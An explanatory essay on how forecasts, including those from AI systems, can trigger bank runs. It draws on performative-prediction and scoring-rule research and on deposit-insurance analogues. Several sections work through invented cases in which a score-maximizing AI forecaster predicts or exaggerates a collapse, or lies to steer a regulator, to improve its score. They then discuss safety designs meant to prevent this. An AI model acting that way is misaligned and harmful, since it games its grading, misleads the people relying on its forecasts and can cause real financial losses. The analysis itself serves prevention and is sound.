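Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a version of the global-games theory to work out how AI might change runs. In their model, a crisis happens if the share of investors who run reaches a level *θ*, so a low *θ* means a fragile system. Staying costs *c* and pays *v* if there is no crisis. AI agents always get out in time when they try to, while humans succeed only with probability *h*. If AI agents make up a share *μ* of investors, a crisis happens whenever *θ* is below

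*θ*\* = (*c*/*v*)[(1 − *μ*)*h* + *μ*]

If *c*/*v* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 without AI agents. It rises to 0.40 if half of the investors are AI agents and to 0.50 if all of them are. A bank that would collapse if 35 percent of its depositors ran is therefore safe from a run only in the first case. Faster exits make everyone, including the humans, more willing to run, because those who stay are more likely to be left with the losses.

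AI may also give investors more accurate private information. In the model, this doesn't change the threshold, but it makes investors act more alike, so almost nobody runs on a bank just above the threshold and almost everybody runs on one just below it.

The third effect matters most for an influential forecaster. If depositors all rely on the same AI system, or on systems trained on similar data, their separate estimates of the bank's health effectively become one public signal. That can bring back the second equilibrium that Goldstein and Pauzner's model rules out. Danielsson and Uthemann add that a small amount of coordinated misinformation could be enough to start a run. These arguments are theoretical and assume that AI agents rationally pursue their own payoffs.

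Simulations suggest that the kind of AI matters too. In May 2026, the European Central Bank published experiments in which AI agents played investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund, according to Arab48's *القرار للوكلاء* (2026). Some used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded. In some conditions, all of these agents withdrew even when the fund's fundamentals were strong. Agents based on large language models did this less, but their decisions became more varied and harder to predict when the fundamentals were middling.

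Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a language model to play human depositors who can read each other's posts. They ran the simulation with 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points. Giving depositors more social connections, with the bank's condition unchanged, made runs more likely and faster. Uninsured depositors withdrew much more often than insured ones. The simulation also reproduced the order in which banks failed in 2023, but this is weak support because they had used data from that crisis to set it up. They call the work a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

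### Why predicting a collapse can score best

None of these studies includes a forecaster whose own reward depends on being right. An invented example shows what could go wrong with one. Suppose that when an AI system publishes a probability *p* that a certain bank will fail, the true probability becomes

*F*(*p*) = *b* + 0.9/(1 + exp(−10(*p* − 0.5)))

Here *b* is roughly the probability that the bank will fail even if the forecast frightens nobody, and the rest is the probability that frightened depositors add. A low forecast adds almost nothing to the probability of failure, and a high one adds nearly 0.9.

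Suppose also that the system's operators grade it by squared error. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when failure and survival are equally likely. Forecasts don't affect the weather, so a weather forecaster can't change the second part and does best by reporting *q* honestly. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. But a forecaster that can influence the outcome can also reduce its average penalty by making the outcome more certain.

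At a fixed point the forecast is accurate, so the first part is zero and the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*):

| Underlying risk (*b*) | Fixed point | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.8% | 0.027 |
| 0.02 | 52.4% | 0.249 |
| 0.02 | 90.5% | 0.086 |
| 0.09 | 10.7% | 0.096 |
| 0.09 | 46.7% | 0.249 |
| 0.09 | 98.3% | 0.017 |

For the healthier bank, the calm forecast has the lowest penalty, but for the weaker bank, the forecast of collapse does. A calm forecast for the weaker bank would have been equally accurate, and the bank would then have had almost a 90 percent chance of surviving.

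As *b* rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the fixed point with the lowest penalty jumps from 5 percent to 95 percent, with the switch occurring when *b* passes 0.05. A slight worsening of the bank's condition could therefore lead a score-maximizing forecaster to switch from reassuring depositors to causing a run.

Grading an AI system with a proper scoring rule isn't enough to make it behave this way. If its operators train it only on past events, which its forecasts could not have affected, the training doesn't directly reward influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. The system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might also learn from historical data to pursue accuracy, and keep doing so once its forecasts can affect events.

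Competition between systems could have the same effect. Suppose a newspaper tests two systems on many banks with *b* = 0.09. One always announces 11 percent and the other always announces 98 percent. Both forecasts match the share of banks that fail, but the second system has much smaller errors on individual banks. If the newspaper judged the systems by their records, it would keep the second, and nearly all the banks that system covered would fail.

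### Why the best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate

In this example, the forecaster can lower its average penalty further by exaggerating. If it announces that the healthier bank cannot fail, the penalty falls from 0.0272 to 0.0260, although the true risk of failure would then be 2.6 percent. The best-scoring forecast for the weaker bank is that failure is certain, although the true risk would then be 98.4 percent.

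The reason is that moving slightly away from a fixed point costs almost nothing in accuracy but makes the outcome more predictable. At a fixed point, the average penalty changes with the forecast at the rate

(1 − 2*p*)*F*′(*p*)

where *F*′(*p*) is how fast the true probability rises with the forecast. This is zero only if *p* is exactly one half or the forecast has no influence there. In all other cases, the forecaster gains by shading its answer towards certainty.

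Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report is optimal when forecasts have no influence), there are cases where only one fixed point exists and some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the reaction function varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common in their simulations.

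In the newspaper example, the accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have an average squared error of 0.09. But if the AI system announces that a run is certain, the readers' reaction makes the true probability 94.6 percent, and the average squared error falls to 0.054. No other forecast does as well, so a system that maximized its score would announce that a run is certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to limit the inaccuracy. The error of the best-scoring forecast can't exceed the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by a number that depends on the scoring rule. Designers can choose a rule that makes this number as small as they like for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as whether a bank will survive, merge or fail.

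Another remedy is to grade the forecast only on the first part of the penalty, (*p* − *q*)², which removes the reward for predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that scoring a forecast on an unbiased estimate of its distance from the truth gives accurate forecasts the best expected score. That estimate is hard to get for a single bank, which fails or survives only once. If two identical banks received the same forecast and their fates were otherwise independent, the operators could multiply the forecast's errors for the two banks, and the product would equal (*p* − *q*)² on average.

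Even a perfect version of this remedy would give an accurate forecast of 11 percent the same score as an accurate forecast of 98 percent. It would remove the forecaster's reason to prefer a collapse without giving it a reason to avoid one.

AI safety researchers have proposed several designs that deal with this choice or avoid it, but all of them leave depositors' reasons to run unchanged. Full deposit insurance would shrink the 0.9 in the formula to almost zero. The bank's risk would then be about *b* whatever anyone announced, and an ordinary proper scoring rule would reward the forecaster for reporting it.

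### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One design, associated with the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is to ask an AI system how likely an event would be if nobody read its answer. The answer can't affect the situation it describes, so there is only one correct answer. To grade the system, its operators could withhold a few randomly chosen answers from all readers and score only those.

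Suppose the healthier bank has a 6 percent risk of failure without a forecast. Publishing the system's answer of 6 percent reassures depositors and lowers the risk to about 3 percent. But if depositors are already nervous and the risk without a forecast is 60 percent, publishing that figure raises the risk to 68 percent.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the question rests on a premise its askers know is false, because they will read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in.

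Asking the system repeatedly can also bring the problem back, as the blog post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* explains. Each new answer assumes that nobody will read it, but accounts for how people reacted to the previous one. For the nervous depositors, the successive answers would be 60, 68, 79 and 87 percent, eventually settling at about 90. Two AI systems that learn of each other's forecasts could drift in the same way, even if neither accounts for the effect of its own. The post suggests asking the system to assume that people will ignore every such forecast, including those from other systems.

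A forecast made as if no one will read it is more useful to a bank supervisor than to a newspaper. The supervisor wants to know how weak the bank is before any announcement, and can keep the answer private, which makes the assumption nearly true. A newspaper's readers may include uninsured depositors, who want to know what will happen once everyone else has read the forecast too.

### Making forecasters compete

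A forecaster can also describe what would happen under each possible response and leave the choice to someone else. Boeken and colleagues show that this can restore a single correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. In that case, for example, the forecast "if the regulator arranges this rescue, the bank has a 50% chance of surviving" stays correct after people hear it.

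The forecaster can still influence which rescue the regulator chooses. Suppose rescue A would save the bank half the time and rescue B a quarter of the time. (The numbers come from a more abstract example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which Hudson repeats.) The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports honestly, the regulator chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A would work only 20 percent of the time, the regulator chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The lie about A doesn't lower the forecaster's score because the regulator never tries A.

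Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. An easier question then raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the regulator towards it. The regulator also has to commit to a rule for dealing with disagreement, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each option.

If one of two forecasters now tells the lie about A, the regulator believes the honest one and chooses A. The honest forecaster expects to finish 0.22 ahead and the liar 0.22 behind. Hudson proves that the regulator chooses the best option under this arrangement, and that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In a simple simulated environment, zero-sum training made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned.

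The main results assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. They also require a single decision-maker who chooses one option, which fits a regulator but not thousands of depositors deciding separately.

Competition between forecasters can fail badly when their forecasts go straight to the public. Suppose depositors react to the average of two forecasts about the weaker bank in the invented example. If both forecasters announce 11 percent, either one can win by switching to 100 percent, because the average forecast rises to about 55 percent and the true risk to 66 percent, which is closer to 100 than to 11. If both announce 98 percent, neither can win by switching. Zero-sum scoring would thus undermine the calm forecast and support the forecast of collapse for the weaker bank, and do the opposite for the healthier one.

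### Answering with a range

People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, so Heitzig accepts that forecasts will influence people. He worries that an AI system with several accurate answers could learn to pick the one that leads to the outcome it prefers. He wants to remove that choice by having the system follow a fixed rule to find the set of probabilities it reports.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10 percent would discourage everyone and come true. A confident forecast of 90 percent would also come true, and so would one of 80 percent, though at 80 percent a small change in expectations would push the result towards 10 or 90. Whichever number the system chooses, it makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make.

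Requiring the resulting probability to fall inside the reported set isn't enough. A report of "between 0 and 100 percent" always meets this requirement but is useless. The set containing only 10 percent also meets it, as does the set containing only 90 percent, so the system would still have to choose which set to report.

Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition. Someone who hears a set of probabilities may settle on any part of it and act as though that part were the whole answer. The set *C* must contain every probability that could result from this, and nothing else:

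*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}

Here *f*(*C*′) is the probability that results when people act on the part *C*′. The empty part stands for a refusal to answer, so the set always includes the probability that would result if the system gave no forecast. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the condition exists, and the system reports that set. It can find or approximate this set by starting with the no-forecast probability and repeatedly adding whatever would result if people acted on the values found so far.

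In a numerical version of the startup story, the startup has a 40 percent chance of success if the system gives no forecast. The smallest set runs from 10 to about 26 percent, with a few isolated values up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 percent because readers who start from 40 percent never reach the optimistic outcome. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every accurate single forecast. Its range is 10 to 90 percent, and a founder who heard it would have about a 41 percent chance of success.

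The answer is simpler under three conditions: the system may report only a continuous range, a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, and a range provokes only reactions that some single number in it would also provoke. The answer then runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. For the healthier bank, it would be "3 to 6 percent" if depositors started out calm and "60 to 90 percent" if they started out nervous. The second answer would still give uninsured depositors a strong reason to withdraw.

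People must still choose between the narrow rule and the even-handed one, which Heitzig treats as a real modelling decision. The system must also estimate how people would react to answers they have never received. Only the answer it gives produces data, so Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other reactions.

### Written rules for choosing a forecast

The Scientist AI programme, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts that someone has to choose among accurate forecasts and tries to make the choice visible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a Predictor estimates probabilities and a Scaffold, the ordinary program code around it, selects what to publish.

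The developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after it publishes a forecast. They may later add those events to the data for a new training run, but they may not use them to decide which version of the current Predictor to keep. This rules out the newspaper's method of keeping whichever system has the better record on its published forecasts.

The Predictor must still be able to estimate the effects of publishing. It treats a published forecast as an action that can change the future, not as evidence about the bank's past. The Scaffold then looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

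*q* = the Predictor's probability of failure if the Scaffold publishes *q*

This is a fixed point of the Predictor's estimated reaction, not of the true reaction. If no forecast satisfies the equation exactly, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close. If several satisfy it, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig's suggested criteria include calibration, how nearly a forecast satisfies the equation, and a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm.

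For the weaker bank in the invented example, forecasts of 11 and 98 percent both satisfy the equation exactly. Under the harm criterion, the Predictor would choose 11 percent, although 98 percent has the better expected score. This design addresses the choice between accurate forecasts most directly, but it works only if the Predictor knows how depositors will react. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an AI system can't learn from historical data how authorities and financial institutions will respond to the next crisis, partly because the people in charge don't yet know themselves.

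Depositors may also find a calm forecast less reassuring once they learn that the system always publishes the least alarming forecast that would come true. The Predictor would have to account for this reaction, and some banks might no longer have a calm fixed point.

Someone also has to define harm. A calm forecast may prevent a run and still leave an 11 percent chance that the bank fails. If it fails, uninsured depositors who stayed because of the forecast will lose money that some of them might have withdrawn in time after an alarming forecast. A rule that counts only bank failures would ignore those losses.

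Bengio and colleagues confine their safety argument to a single Predictor and leave open what happens when several interact. They also don't claim to prevent harm from honest mistakes or from people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.

Finally, no choice of forecast helps if the bank is so weak that only an alarming one would be accurate. The Scaffold includes a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of serious harm too much. If the guardrail blocks alarming forecasts and lets calm ones through, depositors can infer that a missing forecast was alarming, just as they can infer bad news from the silence of a regulator that publishes only good news.

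## For which other forecasts can the consequences be changed as they were for bank runs?

Deposit insurance makes a forecast of a bank run less dangerous by weakening depositors' reactions to it. Machine-learning researchers have worked out how weak people's reactions to a forecast must be for only one forecast to be accurate. Their result helps show what deposit insurance achieves and what a similar remedy elsewhere would need.

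### How weak the reaction must be

Performative prediction is the machine-learning term for prediction that changes the outcome being predicted. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied developers who repeatedly release a model, collect data on outcomes that its predictions have affected, and fit the best new model to those data. If retraining eventually leaves the model unchanged, the model is at a fixed point.

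Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single fixed point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the sensitivity, the most that outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model. The penalty for errors has a curvature of at least *γ* around its lowest point, and its slope can change at a rate of at most *β*. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

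For a single published probability graded by squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, and *ε* is the steepest slope of the reaction function. The condition is then that raising the forecast by one percentage point must always raise the true probability by less than one point.

In the invented example of an AI system that forecasts bank failures, frightened depositors could add up to 0.9 to a bank's probability of failure. The steepest slope was 2.25, so the condition was not met. If insurance covers enough deposits to reduce the 0.9 to 0.3, the steepest slope falls to 0.75 and only a low fixed point remains. The table shows what happens to the weaker bank when the system first announces a 90 percent risk and its operators then keep correcting the figure to match the result.

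| Forecast | Depositors can add 0.9 | Depositors can add 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 97% | 38% |
| Third | 98% | 16% |
| Fourth | 98% | 10% |
| Eventually | 98.3% | 9.5% |

In the last column, the first alarming forecast still raises the bank's risk of failure to 38 percent. But it is plainly wrong, and correcting it now calms depositors instead of frightening them further. Insurance also improves the forecaster's incentives, because the best-scoring forecast for this bank drops from certain failure to about 7.6 percent, and the true risk would then be about 9.4 percent.

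The condition is stricter than this example needs. If depositors could add 0.6, the steepest slope would be 1.5, yet both banks would still have only a low fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues show, however, that no looser limit on sensitivity would work in every case. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so there is no fixed point and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem also needs a penalty with the right shape. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails.

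Most of this research, like Heitzig's work on ranges, takes people's reactions as given and looks for a good way to predict despite them. Deposit insurance instead reduces *ε* itself, no matter who makes the forecast.

### Five conditions for copying the remedy

The history of deposit insurance suggests what must be true before a government can do the same for another forecast:

1. The harm comes from people's reactions. Insurance cannot save a bank whose loans are already worth less than it owes.
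2. Someone can protect the people who hold still. Insured depositors can safely stay even if everyone else leaves.
3. The guarantor can afford the worst case, and people know it. Depositors ran on insured banks in the 1920s when they doubted the state funds.
4. An outsider can verify the event that triggers payment. Anyone can tell whether a bank has closed, and its records show what it owed each depositor.
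5. Someone can police the extra risks that protection encourages, as examiners and capital rules are meant to do for banks.

The reaction to the forecast must also be unwelcome. Wisconsin uses an early-warning system to predict which high-school students will drop out, so that schools can help them. If the help works, many of the predictions will turn out false, but there is no reason to want schools to react less.

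Some harmful reactions to forecasts correct themselves. Suppose a famous investor says that funds that buy private companies are overpriced. Clients withdraw, and the funds' value falls, as predicted. But because the funds have less to spend, they buy only the most promising companies, so their later returns may rise. A guarantee against falling prices would be a poor remedy here, because nobody knows the right price to guarantee and investors could take any risk they liked.

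### Empty shelves

In December 1973, the American television host Johnny Carson joked about a shortage of toilet paper, after a congressman had warned that one was possible. Viewers rushed to stock up and emptied the shelves of many shops. Stocking up made sense for each shopper if the others were going to do the same.

Even a limited stockpile can remove that reason. Suppose 1,000 households use one pack a week each, and the local shops receive 1,000 packs a week. If every household decides to keep four extra packs at home, the shops need 4,000 more at once, but demand drops when the cupboards are full. A reserve of 4,000 packs would therefore cover all the panic buying, and shoppers who knew about the reserve would have little reason to start.

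A promise of money would not work for shortages, since a household that needs the goods can't use a refund. The FDIC can insure far more in deposits than it holds in cash, but a stockpile must physically contain the goods. Stockpiling is cheap for toilet paper, expensive for medicines that expire, and impossible for fresh food. If a shortage comes from a factory fire rather than from people's reactions, the stockpile can only delay it. Companies may also keep less stock of their own once the government has a stockpile.

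Shops more often limit each customer to one or two packs, which is a form of suspension. The limit takes effect immediately, but the shop, like a bank that stops paying out, can't tell customers who are buying out of fear from those who need more because they have large families.

### An attack on a currency

A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for foreign money at a fixed rate. The economist Maurice Obstfeld published an example in 1996 that shows how a forecast could lead a government to break this promise. Two traders each hold 6 units of the currency and can sell them to the government at a cost of 1. If they exhaust the government's reserves of foreign money, the currency loses value, and they gain half a unit for every unit they sold before the reserves ran out. A trader who doesn't sell gains nothing.

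| Government's reserves | Profit from selling alone | Profit each if both sell | Forecasts that can come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −1 | The peg holds |
| 10 | −1 | 1.5 | The peg holds, or the peg breaks |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | The peg breaks |

With reserves of 10, neither trader can break the currency peg alone, so each sells only if they expect the other to sell. Raising the reserves to 20 removes the bad equilibrium, in which both sell, just as a full deposit guarantee removes the bank run.

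The condition that usually isn't met is that the government can afford to keep its promise. A government can create its own money to repay depositors, but when traders sell its currency, it can't create the foreign money they demand in exchange, and they can borrow more of the currency to sell. On 16 September 1992, Britain spent billions of pounds' worth of reserves defending sterling's peg to other European currencies and announced two large interest rate increases, but it gave up the peg that evening. The weakness of Britain's economy, which high interest rates were making worse, also contributed to the failure.

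The remedy works better when the guarantor can create what people are demanding. In 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, and the high interest they charged made this more likely. The European Central Bank (ECB) promised to buy the bonds of governments in such trouble, without a fixed limit. Borrowing costs fell sharply, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the programme. It also tried to limit the added risk by offering help only to governments that agreed to reforms.

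### Recession forecasts

People who expect a recession save more in case they lose their jobs, and companies postpone new factories. Both reactions reduce spending and make the recession worse. Suppose that spending would fall by 2 percent if nobody expected a recession, and that each percentage point in the forecast adds *k* points to the fall. The only accurate forecast is then

fall in spending = 2/(1 − *k*)

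If *k* is 0.6, spending falls by 5 percent. If unemployment insurance makes workers less anxious and reduces *k* to 0.4, spending falls by about 3.3 percent. In this invented example, there is only one accurate forecast even without insurance, so insurance helps by making that forecast less gloomy, not by removing a bad equilibrium.

The United States created its unemployment insurance system in 1935, a year after federal deposit insurance began. The system meets several of the conditions reasonably well. Employers' records show who has lost a job, governments can borrow to pay claims, and officials can require claimants to look for work. But unemployment insurance replaces only part of a worker's wages for a limited time, so a worker who fears unemployment still has good reason to save.

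Companies have no similar insurance against weak demand, so a gloomy forecast can still reduce investment. An insurer that promised to pay for unsold cars could not verify whether a recession or a bad design had put buyers off. It also could not control the risks carmakers took, and they would have less reason to cut production when demand fell.

### The fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he fears that the other, afraid of the same thing, is about to shoot. Schelling used the story to explain how two nuclear powers could start a war that neither wanted.

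A simple calculation shows how a forecast could set this off. Suppose that a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first and would lose *r* to the rival's surviving weapons if it struck first itself. If *q* is the probability that the rival is about to attack, waiting costs 100*q* on average, so striking first looks better when

*q* > *r*/100

If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, *r* might be 20, and a forecast of a 30 percent risk of attack would be enough to cause a first strike. If the rival keeps many of its missiles on submarines that nobody can find, *r* might be 95, and the same forecast would give no reason to strike. The rival can work this out too, so it has less reason to fear an attack or launch one, and the risk itself should fall.

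Nuclear weapons that are hard to destroy are probably the closest match to deposit insurance outside finance, because they make waiting safe for a country that expects an attack. Each country therefore benefits when its rival's weapons are also hard to destroy, since the rival can then wait safely too. Missiles on submarines are one example, and the United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear missiles on patrol in 1960.

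However, there is no outside guarantor, so each country has to pay for its own protection, and many could never afford it. Leaders who feel safe from an all-out attack may also behave more aggressively in smaller conflicts, and no one can police that added risk. Verification matters in a different way here because each side must believe that the other's weapons would survive, and a better method of finding submarines could undermine that belief.

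### Credit scores and other predictions about individuals

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The borrower can't prevent this by ignoring the prediction, because the lender is the one who acts on it. To copy deposit insurance, a government would have to protect lenders who charge an ordinary rate.

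Suppose a lender needs to earn 4 percent on average and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. The probability of default is 2 percent plus half the interest rate. At a rate of 4 percent, 4 percent of borrowers default, and the lender falls short of its target. It raises the rate, more borrowers default, and it has to raise the rate again. The process settles at an interest rate of 14.8 percent and a default rate of 9.4 percent.

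If the government guarantees the loans in full, the lender can charge 4 percent, and only 4 percent of borrowers default. This removes the harmful reaction, but the guarantor still pays about 4.2 for every 100 lent, because some borrowers would have defaulted anyway. Unlike insurance for a sound bank, the guarantee is therefore expensive even when everyone behaves as hoped. A fully guaranteed lender also has no reason to check whether borrowers can repay.

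When a lender refuses a loan, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid, so a wrong prediction may never be discovered. The same is true when an employer rejects a job applicant because of a low score. In such cases it may be better to change what the decision-maker does with the prediction, for instance by limiting how much a low score can raise the interest rate, or by lending to a few low-scoring applicants to find out whether they repay.

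### A safeguard that made investors leave early

Money market funds invest in short-term debt and usually let investors withdraw on any day, but they have no deposit insurance. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, investors withdrew more than $300 billion within days from prime funds, which lend mainly to companies and banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates money market funds, tried to prevent another run by letting prime funds suspend withdrawals.

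In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule, in force from October 2016, for prime funds whose weekly liquid assets (those they could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 percent of the total. Such a fund could close a "gate" on withdrawals for up to ten business days in any 90-day period, or charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent. Kara Stein, one of two commissioners out of five who voted against the rule, warned that investors would rush to leave before a gate closed.

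An example shows why she was worried. Suppose a fund has 100 in assets, of which 40 are liquid, and pays departing investors from the liquid part. Once they have withdrawn a little over 14, the liquid share drops below 30 percent. The fund still has nearly 26 in liquid assets, so it is in no danger of running out that day. But anyone who expects others to withdraw that much has a reason to leave before them.

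In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, investors withdrew $96 billion, or about 30 percent of assets, from prime funds for institutions within two weeks. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that withdrawals accelerated as a fund's liquid assets fell toward 30 percent, the threshold the rule linked to gates. Low liquidity alone could have frightened investors, but withdrawals did not depend on the assets a fund could turn into cash within a day, which the rule did not link to gates. Withdrawals also did not accelerate near 30 percent in 2008, before the rule existed.

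*Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) provides another test by comparing dollar funds based outside the United States that were subject to similar gates and fees with exempt funds that had the same kind of investors. Daily withdrawals were 1.3 percentage points smaller at the exempt funds. Ordinary savers paid no attention to the threshold, but they withdrew from funds whose managers also ran a fund that institutions were fleeing.

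These studies suggest that the gates worsened a run that the pandemic had started. Only one fund fell below the threshold, and it never imposed a gate. The possibility of a gate was enough to make investors leave, because the rule did not protect those who stayed. In Diamond's example of suspension, those who waited were sure of receiving 1.81, whereas an investor who stayed in a prime fund risked losing access to cash during a crisis, when it would be most useful.

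The SEC and a presidential working group also concluded that fear of gates or fees had probably added to the withdrawals, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023). Crane Data, which follows the industry, reports that the SEC thought the threshold had made managers reluctant to use their liquid assets. This reluctance makes the assets much less useful in a run.

The SEC (2023) abolished the gates in a rule it adopted on 12 July. Prime funds for institutions must now charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of assets, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial. The fee makes departing investors pay the cost they impose on those who stay. This is closer to the logic of the 100-depositor game, where nobody would run if leaving early paid only 1. Investors might still try to leave a day before the fee applies, so its effect in the next crisis is uncertain.

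Governments could also reward investors who don't run. In the game, a bonus of 0.1 for everyone who waits would raise the tipping point only from about 50 withdrawals to 54. The bonus would have to exceed 1 to give a lone depositor a reason to stay while the other 99 leave, and a partial run would remain possible until the bonus reached about 1.33. A reward that works is therefore almost as large as a guarantee. If the government had to pay it whether or not anyone ran, it would also cost more than a guarantee in calm times.

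### Measuring a forecaster's influence

Before a government builds a remedy, it needs to know whether a forecaster is influential enough to matter. *Performative Power* (2022) introduces a measure of this influence. Let *z*(*u*) describe what person *u* does now, and *z*_f(*u*) what that person would do if the forecaster took action *f*. Performative power is

*P* = the largest value, over all possible actions *f*, of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*)

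The average is over everyone in the population. An investigator doesn't have to try every action, because the forecaster's power is at least as large as the effect of any one of them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how to estimate Google's power over a shopping-comparison site. In experiments, consistently moving the top search result down could divert up to 66 percent of its traffic. Suppose the effect is a fifth smaller on average over the top two positions, 80 percent of the site's search visitors come through Google, and 70 percent of those come while the site is in one of those positions. Google could influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30 percent, of the site's search traffic. For a company to have this much influence, it has to reach many people and they have to react strongly to what it shows them.

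The same method gives a rough figure for a bank. Suppose the owners of 40 percent of a bank's uninsured deposits use the same AI system, and a warning would make them withdraw half of that money. The warning would remove about 19 percent of all deposits at a bank where 94 percent are uninsured, as at Silicon Valley Bank, and about 9 percent at a bank with the national average of about 43 percent. In the 100-depositor game, a bank whose investments would return 1.5, but sell for only 80 cents on the dollar in a hurry, has a tipping point of 15 withdrawals. If the same tipping point applied to both banks, the warning could start a run only at the first.

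This estimate is probably too low for a real run. The calculation for Google assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's, but depositors withdraw when they see others leaving, and a trial that warned a few of them at a time would miss those further withdrawals. Frightening real customers to measure their reaction would also be hard to justify. A safer start would be to record which forecasts people saw and what they did next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such records are necessary, but not always sufficient, for separating a prediction's effect from whatever prompted it.

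Competition reduces performative power in theory. Morgenstern already distinguished between a single authoritative forecast and several competing ones, and *Performative Power* includes a model in which two firms offering perfect substitutes have no performative power. But competition would not protect banks if competing AI systems, having learned from similar data, all warned the same depositors on the same afternoon.

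### Who has to act, and how fast

An AI company can measure its system's influence and change what the system publishes, but it can't credibly insure trillions of dollars of deposits or build a country's missile submarines. Those remedies usually need a legislature, a central bank or a military budget, so the organization that creates the new influence can rarely make it harmless itself.

Governments are also slow. Congress considered deposit insurance for 47 years before adopting it. After the 2008 run on money market funds, the SEC took about six years to adopt gates and another nine to abolish them. AI companies release new models every few months, and a system can gain millions of users before a legislature holds a hearing on it.

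Officials can move much faster if they already have the legal authority. On 18 March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend banks money to buy assets from money market funds, under emergency powers Congress had granted long before. Lending began five days later. In the following two weeks, according to Li and colleagues, daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points, with larger gains at the less liquid funds. Similar dollar funds outside the United States, which could not use the programme, recovered more slowly.
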